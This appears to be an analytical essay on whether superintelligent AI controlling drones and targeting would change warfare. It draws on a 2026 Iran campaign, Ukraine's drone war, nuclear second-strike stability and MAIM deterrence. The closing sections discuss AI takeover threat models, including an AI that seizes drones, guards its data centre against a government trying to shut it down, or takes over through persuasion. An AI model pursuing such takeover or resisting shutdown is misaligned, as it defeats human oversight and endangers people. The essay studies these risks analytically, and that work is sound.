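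The human share varies widely from one kind of fight to another. In the table, the bomber's flight time is half that of the round trips from Missouri to Iran that American crews flew in 2026, which took more than 30 hours. The gun is the one from the earlier example of a base under attack. The other times are illustrative.

| Fight | Human decisions | Everything else | Human share | Greatest possible speed-up |
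|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone flying 10 km at 25 m/s | 30 s | 400 s | 7% | 1.08 |
| Bomber flying from Missouri to Iran | 3 h 45 min | 15 h | 20% | 1.25 |
| Gun defending a base | 6 s | 6 s | 50% | 2 |
| Armed drone already circling above its target | 10 min | 30 s | 95% | 21 |
| Cyberattack prepared in advance | 1 h | 1 s | over 99.9% | about 3,600 |

Human decisions account for most of the delay when the weapon is already in place or travels almost instantly. This is the case for network attacks, jamming, defence against missiles in their last seconds of flight, and strikes by aircraft waiting overhead. The opening minutes Lacey describes are mostly fights of this kind, so his argument is strongest there. It is much weaker for a campaign in which crews spend most of the day flying to their targets.

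A small gain in speed can still matter. If a missile launcher drives away after 90 minutes, cutting the time a strike takes from 100 minutes to 80 makes it possible to hit the launcher.

Amdahl's law also describes a single job, while an army works on many targets at once. The number it can strike in a day depends on the slowest stage of the targeting process. If staff can approve 100 targets a day and the aircraft can hit 400, replacing the staff with instant software quadruples the number of strikes. If the staff can already approve 1,000, the software adds no strikes.

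### What Maven sped up in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days before a ceasefire in April. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how its planners used the Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir. Maven combined satellite and drone pictures, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Anthropic's language model Claude, which Palantir had built into the system, helped to list and rank targets.

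Officials and reporters have described the resulting gain using different measures. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an anonymous official who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Lacey reverses the numbers, attributing a fivefold gain to Maven and a tenfold gain to Claude. Both accounts imply a fiftyfold gain overall, but neither says exactly which steps were timed.

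Even a 50-fold gain in targeting speed produces a much smaller gain across the whole kill chain, which includes flying time. If targeting takes 20 percent of the kill chain's time, doing it ten times faster speeds up the whole chain by a factor of 1.22, and doing it 50 times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.24.

In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 staff. This comparison shows a large saving of labour but no improvement in performance.

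The saving is plausible because the old work was so tedious. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering instantly, an analyst could get through 33 times as much. Software that searches every satellite picture can also find targets that nobody would otherwise have seen. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures.

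Something other than targeting seems to have soon limited the number of strikes. According to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. But American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a similar pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The older version of Maven could apparently have kept up with that, so the added capacity can't explain how many targets American forces struck on an ordinary day. It may have helped them choose better targets or react sooner when one moved.

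The first day looks more favourable to AI. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The British think tank RUSI also says, in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, that the US had not made precision strikes at this rate before in its modern history. But the tenfold figure is hard to accept. On the first day of heavy bombing in Iraq in March 2003, American and allied forces flew about 1,700 sorties, including about 500 cruise missiles. Sorties are not the same as targets, but that many sorties make a pre-Maven limit of about 100 targets a day seem very low.

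Many of the first day's targets in Iran were on lists that planners had made before the war. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* mentions hundreds of preplanned targets. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The military told her that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds.

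Fast decisions probably helped most against targets that moved or appeared during the fighting. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) cites the Pentagon's figure of 4,000 such "dynamic" targets, about 31 percent of the total. For the other 9,000, finishing the paperwork an hour sooner would rarely have mattered much.

Speed also made checking harder. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly children. The school stood on what had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show the change. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likely cause, and RUSI also blames old data. Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played a part. People supposedly reviewed every target, but a reviewer who trusts the software and has little time may approve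 whatever it proposes, in which case human review adds little protection.

### What 13,000 strikes achieved

The Pentagon claimed that US forces had destroyed 80 percent of Iran's air defences, sunk more than 90 percent of its regular navy and attacked about 90 percent of its weapons factories, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will 'Stay Ready'*. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) declared that the administration had met its objectives in 38 days.

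Independent accounts describe a more limited success. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) concludes that the campaign severely weakened Iran's missile, drone and naval forces without destroying them, and that Iran could still attack ships and neighbouring countries. A month into the war, American sources cited in Sullivan's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026) said that strikes had destroyed a third of Iran's missiles and drones and had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. Iran fired on Kuwait, Bahrain and Israel as late as June, according to The Indian Express' *What Trump achieved and failed to achieve in the Iran war*. American intelligence agencies still thought, as they had before the war, that Iran could build a nuclear weapon in less than a year.

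The political results were worse for the United States. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government survived. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's energy supplies normally pass. The Pentagon said it had destroyed more than 95 percent of Iran's naval mines, but months later Iranian forces were still reporting that ships hit mines almost every day.

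Supply was another limit. *What has the Iran war achieved?* (Ruthven, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the United States may have used more than half of its prewar weapons stocks. That probably applies only to certain kinds of missile. A force that uses half of its missiles in 38 days would run out in 76 days at that rate. If it fired five times as fast, as the gain in processing might suggest it could, it would run out in about 15.

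The claim in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, July 2026) that Iran was dictating the terms of peace now looks too strong. An interim understanding collapsed the same month, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), and an American naval blockade has badly hurt Iran's economy. The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that consumer prices had risen almost 86 percent in a year and that talks were at an impasse as the war entered its tenth month. In December, a senior Iranian official said that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

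A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, had said that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Iran's navy and air defences nearly became obsolete, but the country as a whole did not, because it could keep fighting with its surviving mines, missiles and drones, and its government would not accept American terms however quickly targets were destroyed.

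The campaign only partly tests Lacey's claim, because people approved the American strikes and Iran was not running its forces with a comparable AI. The United States also had far better aircraft, so even a quick and complete victory would have been poor evidence about decision speed. The war does show that a side with faster targeting and much better equipment can win nearly every engagement for 38 days and still be fighting over the outcome eight months later.

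### Ukraine's slow front

Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, and drones now cause most of the damage. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) cites a similar figure for Russian tanks, two-thirds, from retired general Mark Milley and former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

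Such figures are based on which weapon made the final hit. A mine may have stopped a tank before a drone hit it, or shelling may have driven away the soldiers who would have jammed the drone. Watling and Reynolds found that drones work better alongside artillery, which disrupts jammers and air defences and forces infantry to take cover.

People still fly most of these drones, and many miss. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in 2025 that 43 percent of the unit's attack flights hit their intended target. A person usually chooses the target even when a drone has terminal guidance, and human pilots did most of the flying for the newer interceptor drones of 2026.

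Swarms of drones that coordinate with each other remain small. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used them in combat more than 100 times, typically with three drones at once. After people set the target area, the drones' software set the timing and order of the strikes. The software also reduced the crew from nine to three. That helps an army short of soldiers, but three drones at once is far short of Lacey's thousands of swarms.

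This technology has not produced quick victories. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calculated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced by an average of 15 to 70 metres a day, so even the fastest took about two weeks to cover a kilometre.

Drones are a large part of the reason. They watch the ground for many kilometres behind the front, so either side can see tanks gathering for an attack and hit them before they arrive. Soldiers therefore move in twos and threes, which lets some slip through but leaves too few to exploit a gap. Minefields, trenches and shortages of infantry slow the advance further. Quicker decisions would remove few of these obstacles. In the earlier table, the crew's decision took only 7 percent of the total time for an attack 10 kilometres away, so eliminating it would make such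 an attack 8 percent faster.

### Have drones transformed war?

Milley and Schmidt argue that AI and drones are rapidly changing how wars are fought, and point out that ten $500 drones can disable a $10 million tank. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls this the era of "precise mass", in which armies use huge numbers of cheap but accurate machines. Lacey thinks nearly all such writers still underestimate the change.

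The political scientist Stephen Biddle, the best-known sceptic, compared tank losses in Ukraine with those of the world wars in *Back in the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) and found that they were not unusual. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year, and armies kept using tanks. Biddle argues that new weapons mostly harm troops who stay exposed. Armies that spread out, use cover and combine infantry, armour and artillery suffer far less, so results depend heavily on how well each side fights. Drones were used both when Ukraine broke through thin defences near Kharkiv in 2022 and when it failed to break through deep ones in 2023.

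In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues describe air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders and examine the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. Drones did well in those wars against forces with weak or badly run air defences, but they were vulnerable to competent air defence and jamming, and needed support from other weapons.

Both arguments have held up only in part. The larger drones that Calcara and colleagues mainly studied did become much less useful over Ukraine once Russia had organised its air defences. But small attack drones, which were far too numerous and cheap to fight with expensive missiles, then replaced artillery as the leading cause of losses. Artillery was still the leading cause when Biddle wrote in 2023. In 2026, soldiers crossing the last few kilometres to the front faced a danger from small drones that hardly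 existed in 2022.

Events have supported the two sceptics more strongly on adaptation. By 2026, both sides in Ukraine had adopted jammers, then fibre-optic cables, nets, interceptors and faster engines in response to each other, and no lead lasted long. Wirtz recalls the strategist Colin Gray's 1996 warning about an earlier wave of military technology, that a method can stop working because it worked before and the enemy has seen it. Wirtz also thinks that a well-supported force with better reconnaissance might push straight through an opponent's drones, but this is still a guess, since neither army in Ukraine has done it on a large scale.

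His other examples show that some successful attacks depend little on quick decisions. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed long-range bombers on the ground. The drones flew for minutes, but Ukrainian officials said the preparation had taken about a year and a half. Wirtz credits ingenuity and daring more than the drones. A superintelligence might have thought of the plan in seconds, but agents would still have had to drive the drones across Russia in trucks.

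### When a mistake moves at machine speed

Very fast forces could also start or widen a war that nobody wanted. Scharre warns that people might still choose whether to begin a conflict but lose the ability to limit or end it when they wish. An accident or an unexpected decision by an AI could cause widespread devastation before anyone intervened. He considers this unlikely in the near or medium term.

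*Army of None* (2018) compares the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices fell by about 9 percent and largely recovered, all within roughly half an hour. Stock exchanges can limit the damage by suspending trading, but no equivalent authority can halt the machines of two opposing armies.

Automatic weapons have already caused smaller accidents. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air defences mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. Crews were supervising the system but had very little time to question it. Nobody fired back because the aircraft were on the same side. If they had belonged to a nervous rival with its own automatic defences, those defences might have fired back within seconds.

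Lacey accepts part of this worry. He says humans must keep the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he also wants military systems to defend themselves without authorisation once an enemy has begun to fight. Those systems would then have to determine whether an enemy had begun to fight, and the false alarms were mistakes about that same question.

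Fast attacks on an enemy's command system can also make a war harder to stop. American forces hit more than 2,000 command targets in Iran, and some Iranian units kept firing after the April ceasefire. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, took this as proof of how badly Iran's communications had suffered, and suggested that Iran find a way to tell its remote troops to stop.

Keeping people in charge also has dangers, because a country that expects to lose its forces in the first few minutes, before its leaders can respond, has a reason to strike early. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how each side may attack mainly because it fears that the other is about to.

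A country that fears an attack may strike first to limit its losses. Suppose, for illustration, that it would lose 50 by striking first, 90 by being struck first, and nothing if peace holds. If it considers only these losses, it will strike when it believes an attack is more than about 56 percent likely (50/90). If automatic defences cut the loss from being struck first to 60, the threshold rises to about 83 percent (50/60). A slower force that can't defend itself in time may therefore be more dangerous in a crisis than a faster one.

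The calculation leaves out the chance that the automatic defences start the war by mistake. It also doesn't depend on the defences being automatic. Hiding forces, spreading them out and keeping spare command posts would also reduce the damage from being struck first, and give leaders hours to find out whether an alarm was real.

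## What would it do to the military balance between states?

A state whose superintelligence won almost every battle would still have to turn those victories into power over another country. It would need enough machines, a way to get them to the war, replacements for losses, a way to hold territory afterwards and protection from retaliation. Better control of the machines would help much more with some of these than with others.

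### How long does it take to build ten million drones?

James Lacey puts Ukraine's drone production at eight million a year, a rate at which a force of 10 million would take 15 months to build. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, gives the same number as the factories' capacity, which is higher than their actual output. That number also covers only first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small short-range machines that a pilot flies through a video headset. Just Security puts their price at $300 to $400 each, so 10 million would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, which a large state could easily afford.

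Ukraine's actual drone output is lower than its capacity. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives output of all kinds of military drones as 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. The defence ministry wanted more than seven million in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*), while independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* expected five or six million. President Zelensky's newer figure of 10 million is also a measure of capacity, although TechRadar's headline, *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*, presents it as output.

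| Annual rate | What it counts | Time to make 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Ukraine's capacity for FPV drones, early 2026 | 15 months |
| 5–6 million | Ukraine's expected output in 2026 | 20–24 months |
| 4 million | Ukraine's output in 2025 | 30 months |
| 100,000 | American output of combat drones | 100 years |
| 73,000 | One Ukrainian company's long-range drones | 137 years |

The last row is the manufacturer FirePoint's own claim, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Producing 200 Long-Range Strike Drones a Day* (2026). Other companies also make long-range strike drones, and FirePoint says it could expand. Still, most FPV drones fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, so a country can't count them towards its total for striking an enemy hundreds of kilometres away.

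The American figure, which Euromaidan Press takes from Bloomberg, counts against the argument. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but a superintelligence that controlled every drone the country makes in a year would have one for every 40 that Ukraine made in 2025. Russia also makes drones in large numbers. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, quoted by Kyiv Post (2026), says Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026.

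Better control can partly make up for producing fewer drones. If Kateryna Bondar's hit rates for Ukraine are right, guided drones hit five times as often as manually flown ones, so 1.6 million guided drones would score as many hits as eight million manually flown ones. This gain would be easier to get by putting software into new drones than by taking over old ones. Vernon's *Fighting for Survival* describes dozens of Ukrainian manufacturers whose many models constantly change, so an AI taking over existing drones would have to learn to fly each model.

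It would also need parts. Ukraine's drone makers at first bought most of their motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards from China. The Ukrainian council says the country has since localised component production, but gives no percentages. In March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained no Chinese parts. The delivery made news, which suggests that such drones were unusual.

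Moving a motor factory to Ukraine doesn't end dependence on China if the motors' magnets still come from there. China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, and an American AI at war with China would lose that supply at once. It might quickly design a motor that needed no rare earths, but somebody would then have to build the production line.

### From the factory to the front

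Shipping millions of drones overseas is easier than getting them to the front. If a packed FPV drone weighs 2 kilograms, 10 million weigh 20,000 tonnes, which one large cargo ship could carry. But if a truck holds 2,000 boxed drones, the army needs 5,000 truckloads, and it has to bring them within 20 kilometres of an enemy that is watching the roads with its own drones.

Planning those journeys is mental work, so an AI could help a great deal. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese military's official media repeatedly promote AI for managing stocks, transport and maintenance.

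A force's ability to replace its losses depends mostly on production. If a force of 10 million drones loses 1 percent of its original number each day, it needs 100,000 new ones a day to stay the same size. Ukraine's full capacity of eight million a year would supply only about 22,000 a day, and the force would be gone in a little over four months. Even a winning force would use up its drones, because an FPV drone usually destroys itself when it hits. A superintelligence could make its drones last longer by choosing better targets and missing less often.

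Holding territory is harder still. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents. In 1995 James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had estimated that keeping order in a hostile country could take 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. That ratio implied 500,000 for Iraq's 25 million people, more than three times the American invasion force.

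Machines could take over some of the work of an occupation, such as watching roads and guarding buildings, but they could not so easily find out who was hiding a weapon if nobody would talk to them. An occupier that cared little about the inhabitants could rely on fear instead of cooperation, and a large drone force would make that easier.

### Is 1991 the right comparison?

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can outweigh numbers. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers in that position would normally want three to five times as many soldiers as the defender, but the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers and still won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

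The comparison is sound only if a lead in invention quickly becomes a lead in weapons that soldiers can use. The coalition built its advantage much more slowly. The M1 tank entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983, so crews had years to practise. The coalition then spent five months assembling its forces in the Gulf, which Iraq allowed, and bombed for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten such delays, but concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down.

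The war also offers some evidence about skill. Stephen Biddle, the sceptic about drones in Ukraine, argued in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the coalition's tiny losses, because US Marine units with tanks designed in the 1960s also lost very few of them. He thought advanced weapons were so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes, such as digging poor positions and failing to post lookouts. If he is right, the effects of skill and equipment multiply, and a superintelligent commander would gain most against a careless enemy.

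The coalition won the 1991 Gulf War without dominating Iraq. It chose to stop short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years. Because stopping was a choice, it doesn't show that the coalition was unable to continue. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a rival that had them could have made continuing far too dangerous.

### Can an AI disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear weapons would not save the weaker side. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and hidden missile launchers. The mouse-sized drones he imagines could sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

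The attacker would have to destroy its opponent's secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the obstacles to this in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them. The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be catastrophic.

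Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles, and they are probably easier to find. AI can already search satellite pictures faster than people can, and it can train on pictures of these trucks from military parades. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks and drive faster. Winter-Levy stresses that such measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

Each mouse-sized drone has to cross a long distance unnoticed, and the defender may need to find only one to raise the alarm. If a million drones each have a one-in-a-million chance of discovery, the defender has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With a billion drones at the same odds, it would find about 1,000. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also thinks miniature drones are unlikely to disable a whole arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might remain.

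The next table shows why near-total success matters so much. It assumes the defender has 300 single-warhead missiles, each of which survives or fails independently of the others.

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors that missile defence stops | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 30 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | none | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
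| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 3% |

Missile defence helps the attacker a great deal because it only has to stop the few missiles that survive the first strike, so Aschenbrenner is right to combine the methods. But failures would probably be correlated. If one type of dummy fooled the AI, it might hide ten real launchers at once. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real arsenal. Lalwani doubts that an AI's certainty that it had found every weapon would persuade a president to order the attack.

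Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons. Many academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter anyone. But American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and a leader who thinks that way might risk an attack that others would call insane.

The defender may also have time to launch before the attacker's missiles arrive, since a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Destroying the defender's headquarters might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically.

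*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best technical case on the other side. It argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike have mostly been financial, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival without such AI would still pay the old price for every new missile or silo.

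Pimpale's own numbers suggest a smaller saving. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration 21 to 22 percent. If AI made both free, the 31 to 51 percent spent on production would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production, which he expects because a $100,000 satellite part may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

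His interceptor example needs an even larger fall in cost. An interceptor starts at $10 million against a $1 million missile and drops to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring it down to the price of the missile.

These projects would also be visible. A rival could see thousands of satellites being launched and spend the years this takes adding decoys and submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this would only gain the rival time, because a state without comparable AI could not improve its defences fast enough. Winter-Levy worries more about a breakthrough in analysing data that a country already collects, because other countries might not notice it.

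Very little of this depends on flying drones better than people do. It depends on sensors, research and factories.

### Why a false belief could still start a war

A state that fears for its nuclear weapons will act on that fear whether or not it is justified. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a warning from RAND researchers that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". The state might then build more weapons, prepare to launch them on the first warning, or let junior officers decide when to fire, all of which make an accident more likely.

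A threatened state might also attack the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, first with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with missiles aimed at data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM as a way to turn an impulse to sabotage that states will have anyway into stable deterrence.

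Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, which he considers 70 percent likely. It would then have to carry out sabotage that delays the American project by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The first step partly depends on nuclear deterrence, because China would have less reason to sabotage the project if it trusted its own missiles.

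In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that the plan's threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Delaney reports the opposite view, that computing is concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to sabotage.

Mazarr also sees no clear point at which a state should attack, since superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and in some fields years before others. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress. Delaney notes that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia, for example, doesn't know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down, so it is more careful. But the same uncertainty could lead a frightened government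 to attack a harmless project.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it, and that progress in chips and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

The two camps give nearly opposite advice. According to Delaney, people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and computer security loose enough for rivals to see what is going on. Mazarr wants governments to hide, disperse and harden their AI systems, and to promise not to attack each other's. His approach seems safer if superintelligence arrives gradually, but if it arrives suddenly, a promise not to attack may not last long.

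### An army that can't refuse

Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but Dario Amodei warns that autonomous weapons could let a small group or even one leader command 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). His worry doesn't depend on whether the drones could beat a foreign power. Aschenbrenner likewise fears that a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would never have to worry about a coup or a popular revolt.

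Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has mattered in the past. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

Swarm software already reduces the number of people who could refuse to take part. Northrop Grumman's team reached 174 machines per operator in its 2021 exercise. At that ratio, 10 million drones would need about 57,000 operators. Counting support staff, the team had 13 machines per person, which would mean about 770,000 people for 10 million drones. An AI commander could replace the operators, but the drivers, mechanics and factory workers would remain until robots replaced them. Those workers could strike, though probably too late to stop an attack with drones that were already charged and in position.

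Unarmed protesters have no jammers or interceptors, so software far simpler than a superintelligence could be enough to suppress them. The danger at home could therefore arrive well before any AI could defeat another great power.

Engineers could also build refusal into the machines. Delaney mentions the idea of an AI that must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a version without that rule. A similar rule could cover orders against a country's own citizens. It would protect them only if the leader couldn't have it removed, and outsiders might find that hard to check. (An AI that disobeyed for reasons of its own would be a different danger.)

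### When both sides have the AI

All of this changes if the rival has comparable AI, which China is trying to get. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to China's military, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles describe using AI to speed up kill chains and coordinate groups of machines. They also report scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI that escapes human control. They caution that journal articles may not reflect what the military does.

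If both sides' controllers are about equally good, their advantages cancel out, and numbers, equipment and geography matter more. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI could shift the balance between quantity and quality. It recommends that the American military use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, local initiative and resistance to cyberattack.

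One example from the report, retold in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, sets 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. ScienceBlog writes that each fighter can kill nine enemies for every one it loses, and that the drones still win "every time". At that exchange ratio, the fighters would win easily. The result makes sense if each fighter is instead nine times as effective as a drone under Lanchester's square law, which multiplies the effectiveness of each unit by the square of the number of units. The fighters' strength is then 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. Even then, "every time" is too strong, because the law fits real battles poorly.

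Such results favour the country that can build more, which Aschenbrenner thinks could be China. He notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expects it to steal American algorithms unless laboratories improve their security. But a small lead in AI could still grow, as Amodei fears.

A lead in control is also easier to copy than a lead in production, which depends on factories that can't be stolen the way software can. A state that steals the control software can erase the lead in a day if it has enough chips to run it.

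## Does it make a fast takeoff more plausible?

The term "fast takeoff" covers only how quickly AI becomes superintelligent. Arguments about AI takeover often merge this with how quickly a superintelligence could gain physical power. An AI might become superintelligent in a week and then wait years for factories to build its robots. Or AI might improve gradually over ten years, while people fill the world with drones and robots, and then seize those machines in an afternoon.

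Skill at commanding swarms is evidence about gaining physical power. It has much less bearing on the speed of takeoff, for which *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If a project doubles its effort while the work becomes twice as hard, the AI improves no faster than before. Winning battles could speed up a takeoff only by bringing the AI more computing power or by removing people who would otherwise stop it, because it doesn't make an algorithm easier to improve.

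Capturing computers would probably add little at first. If an AI runs on a million chips and seizes a data centre with another 100,000, its computing capacity grows by 10 percent, provided nobody has cut the power or wrecked the building.

Better command of drones would not make AI research any faster, but it would make a fast takeoff somewhat harder to interrupt. If a takeoff needed three months and a government would otherwise destroy the AI's data centre after one, drones that protected the building for two more months would let the takeoff finish. But the AI would need those drones from the start, and it would also have to stop missiles and keep the electricity on.

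### What is a lead in AI worth?

Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff would lead to military power, rather than that military power makes a fast takeoff more plausible. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which disputes the argument, the speed of takeoff is his main reason for expecting a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the leading project is six months ahead and a takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If a takeoff lasts five years, the rival is nine-tenths of the way through when the leader finishes, and may be able to defend itself.

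A reader's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), reports that Bostrom expected growth to become exponential after a "crossover point" and thought this could give the leader a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff.

The atomic bomb is a partial test of how much such a lead matters. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. It did not take over the world, but it never seriously tried, so the case can't settle whether it could have. The case does show that inventing a weapon first doesn't immediately provide an arsenal, since the United States still had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947.

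Daniel Kokotajlo listed technologies that could matter in a conventional war around 2040 and argued that a 20-year lead in such fairly ordinary technology might let a small group take over the world. An AI could gain that lead by developing only what human engineers could develop in two decades. He considered better command, intelligence and cyber capabilities more important than everything else on the list combined.

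Kokotajlo also wrote that he had no official expertise, and that becoming an expert would probably make him delete a third of the list. More importantly, he thinks an AI takeover is probable, but that by far the most likely method is persuasion, politics and ideology. An AI that took over this way would have little need to win a battle.

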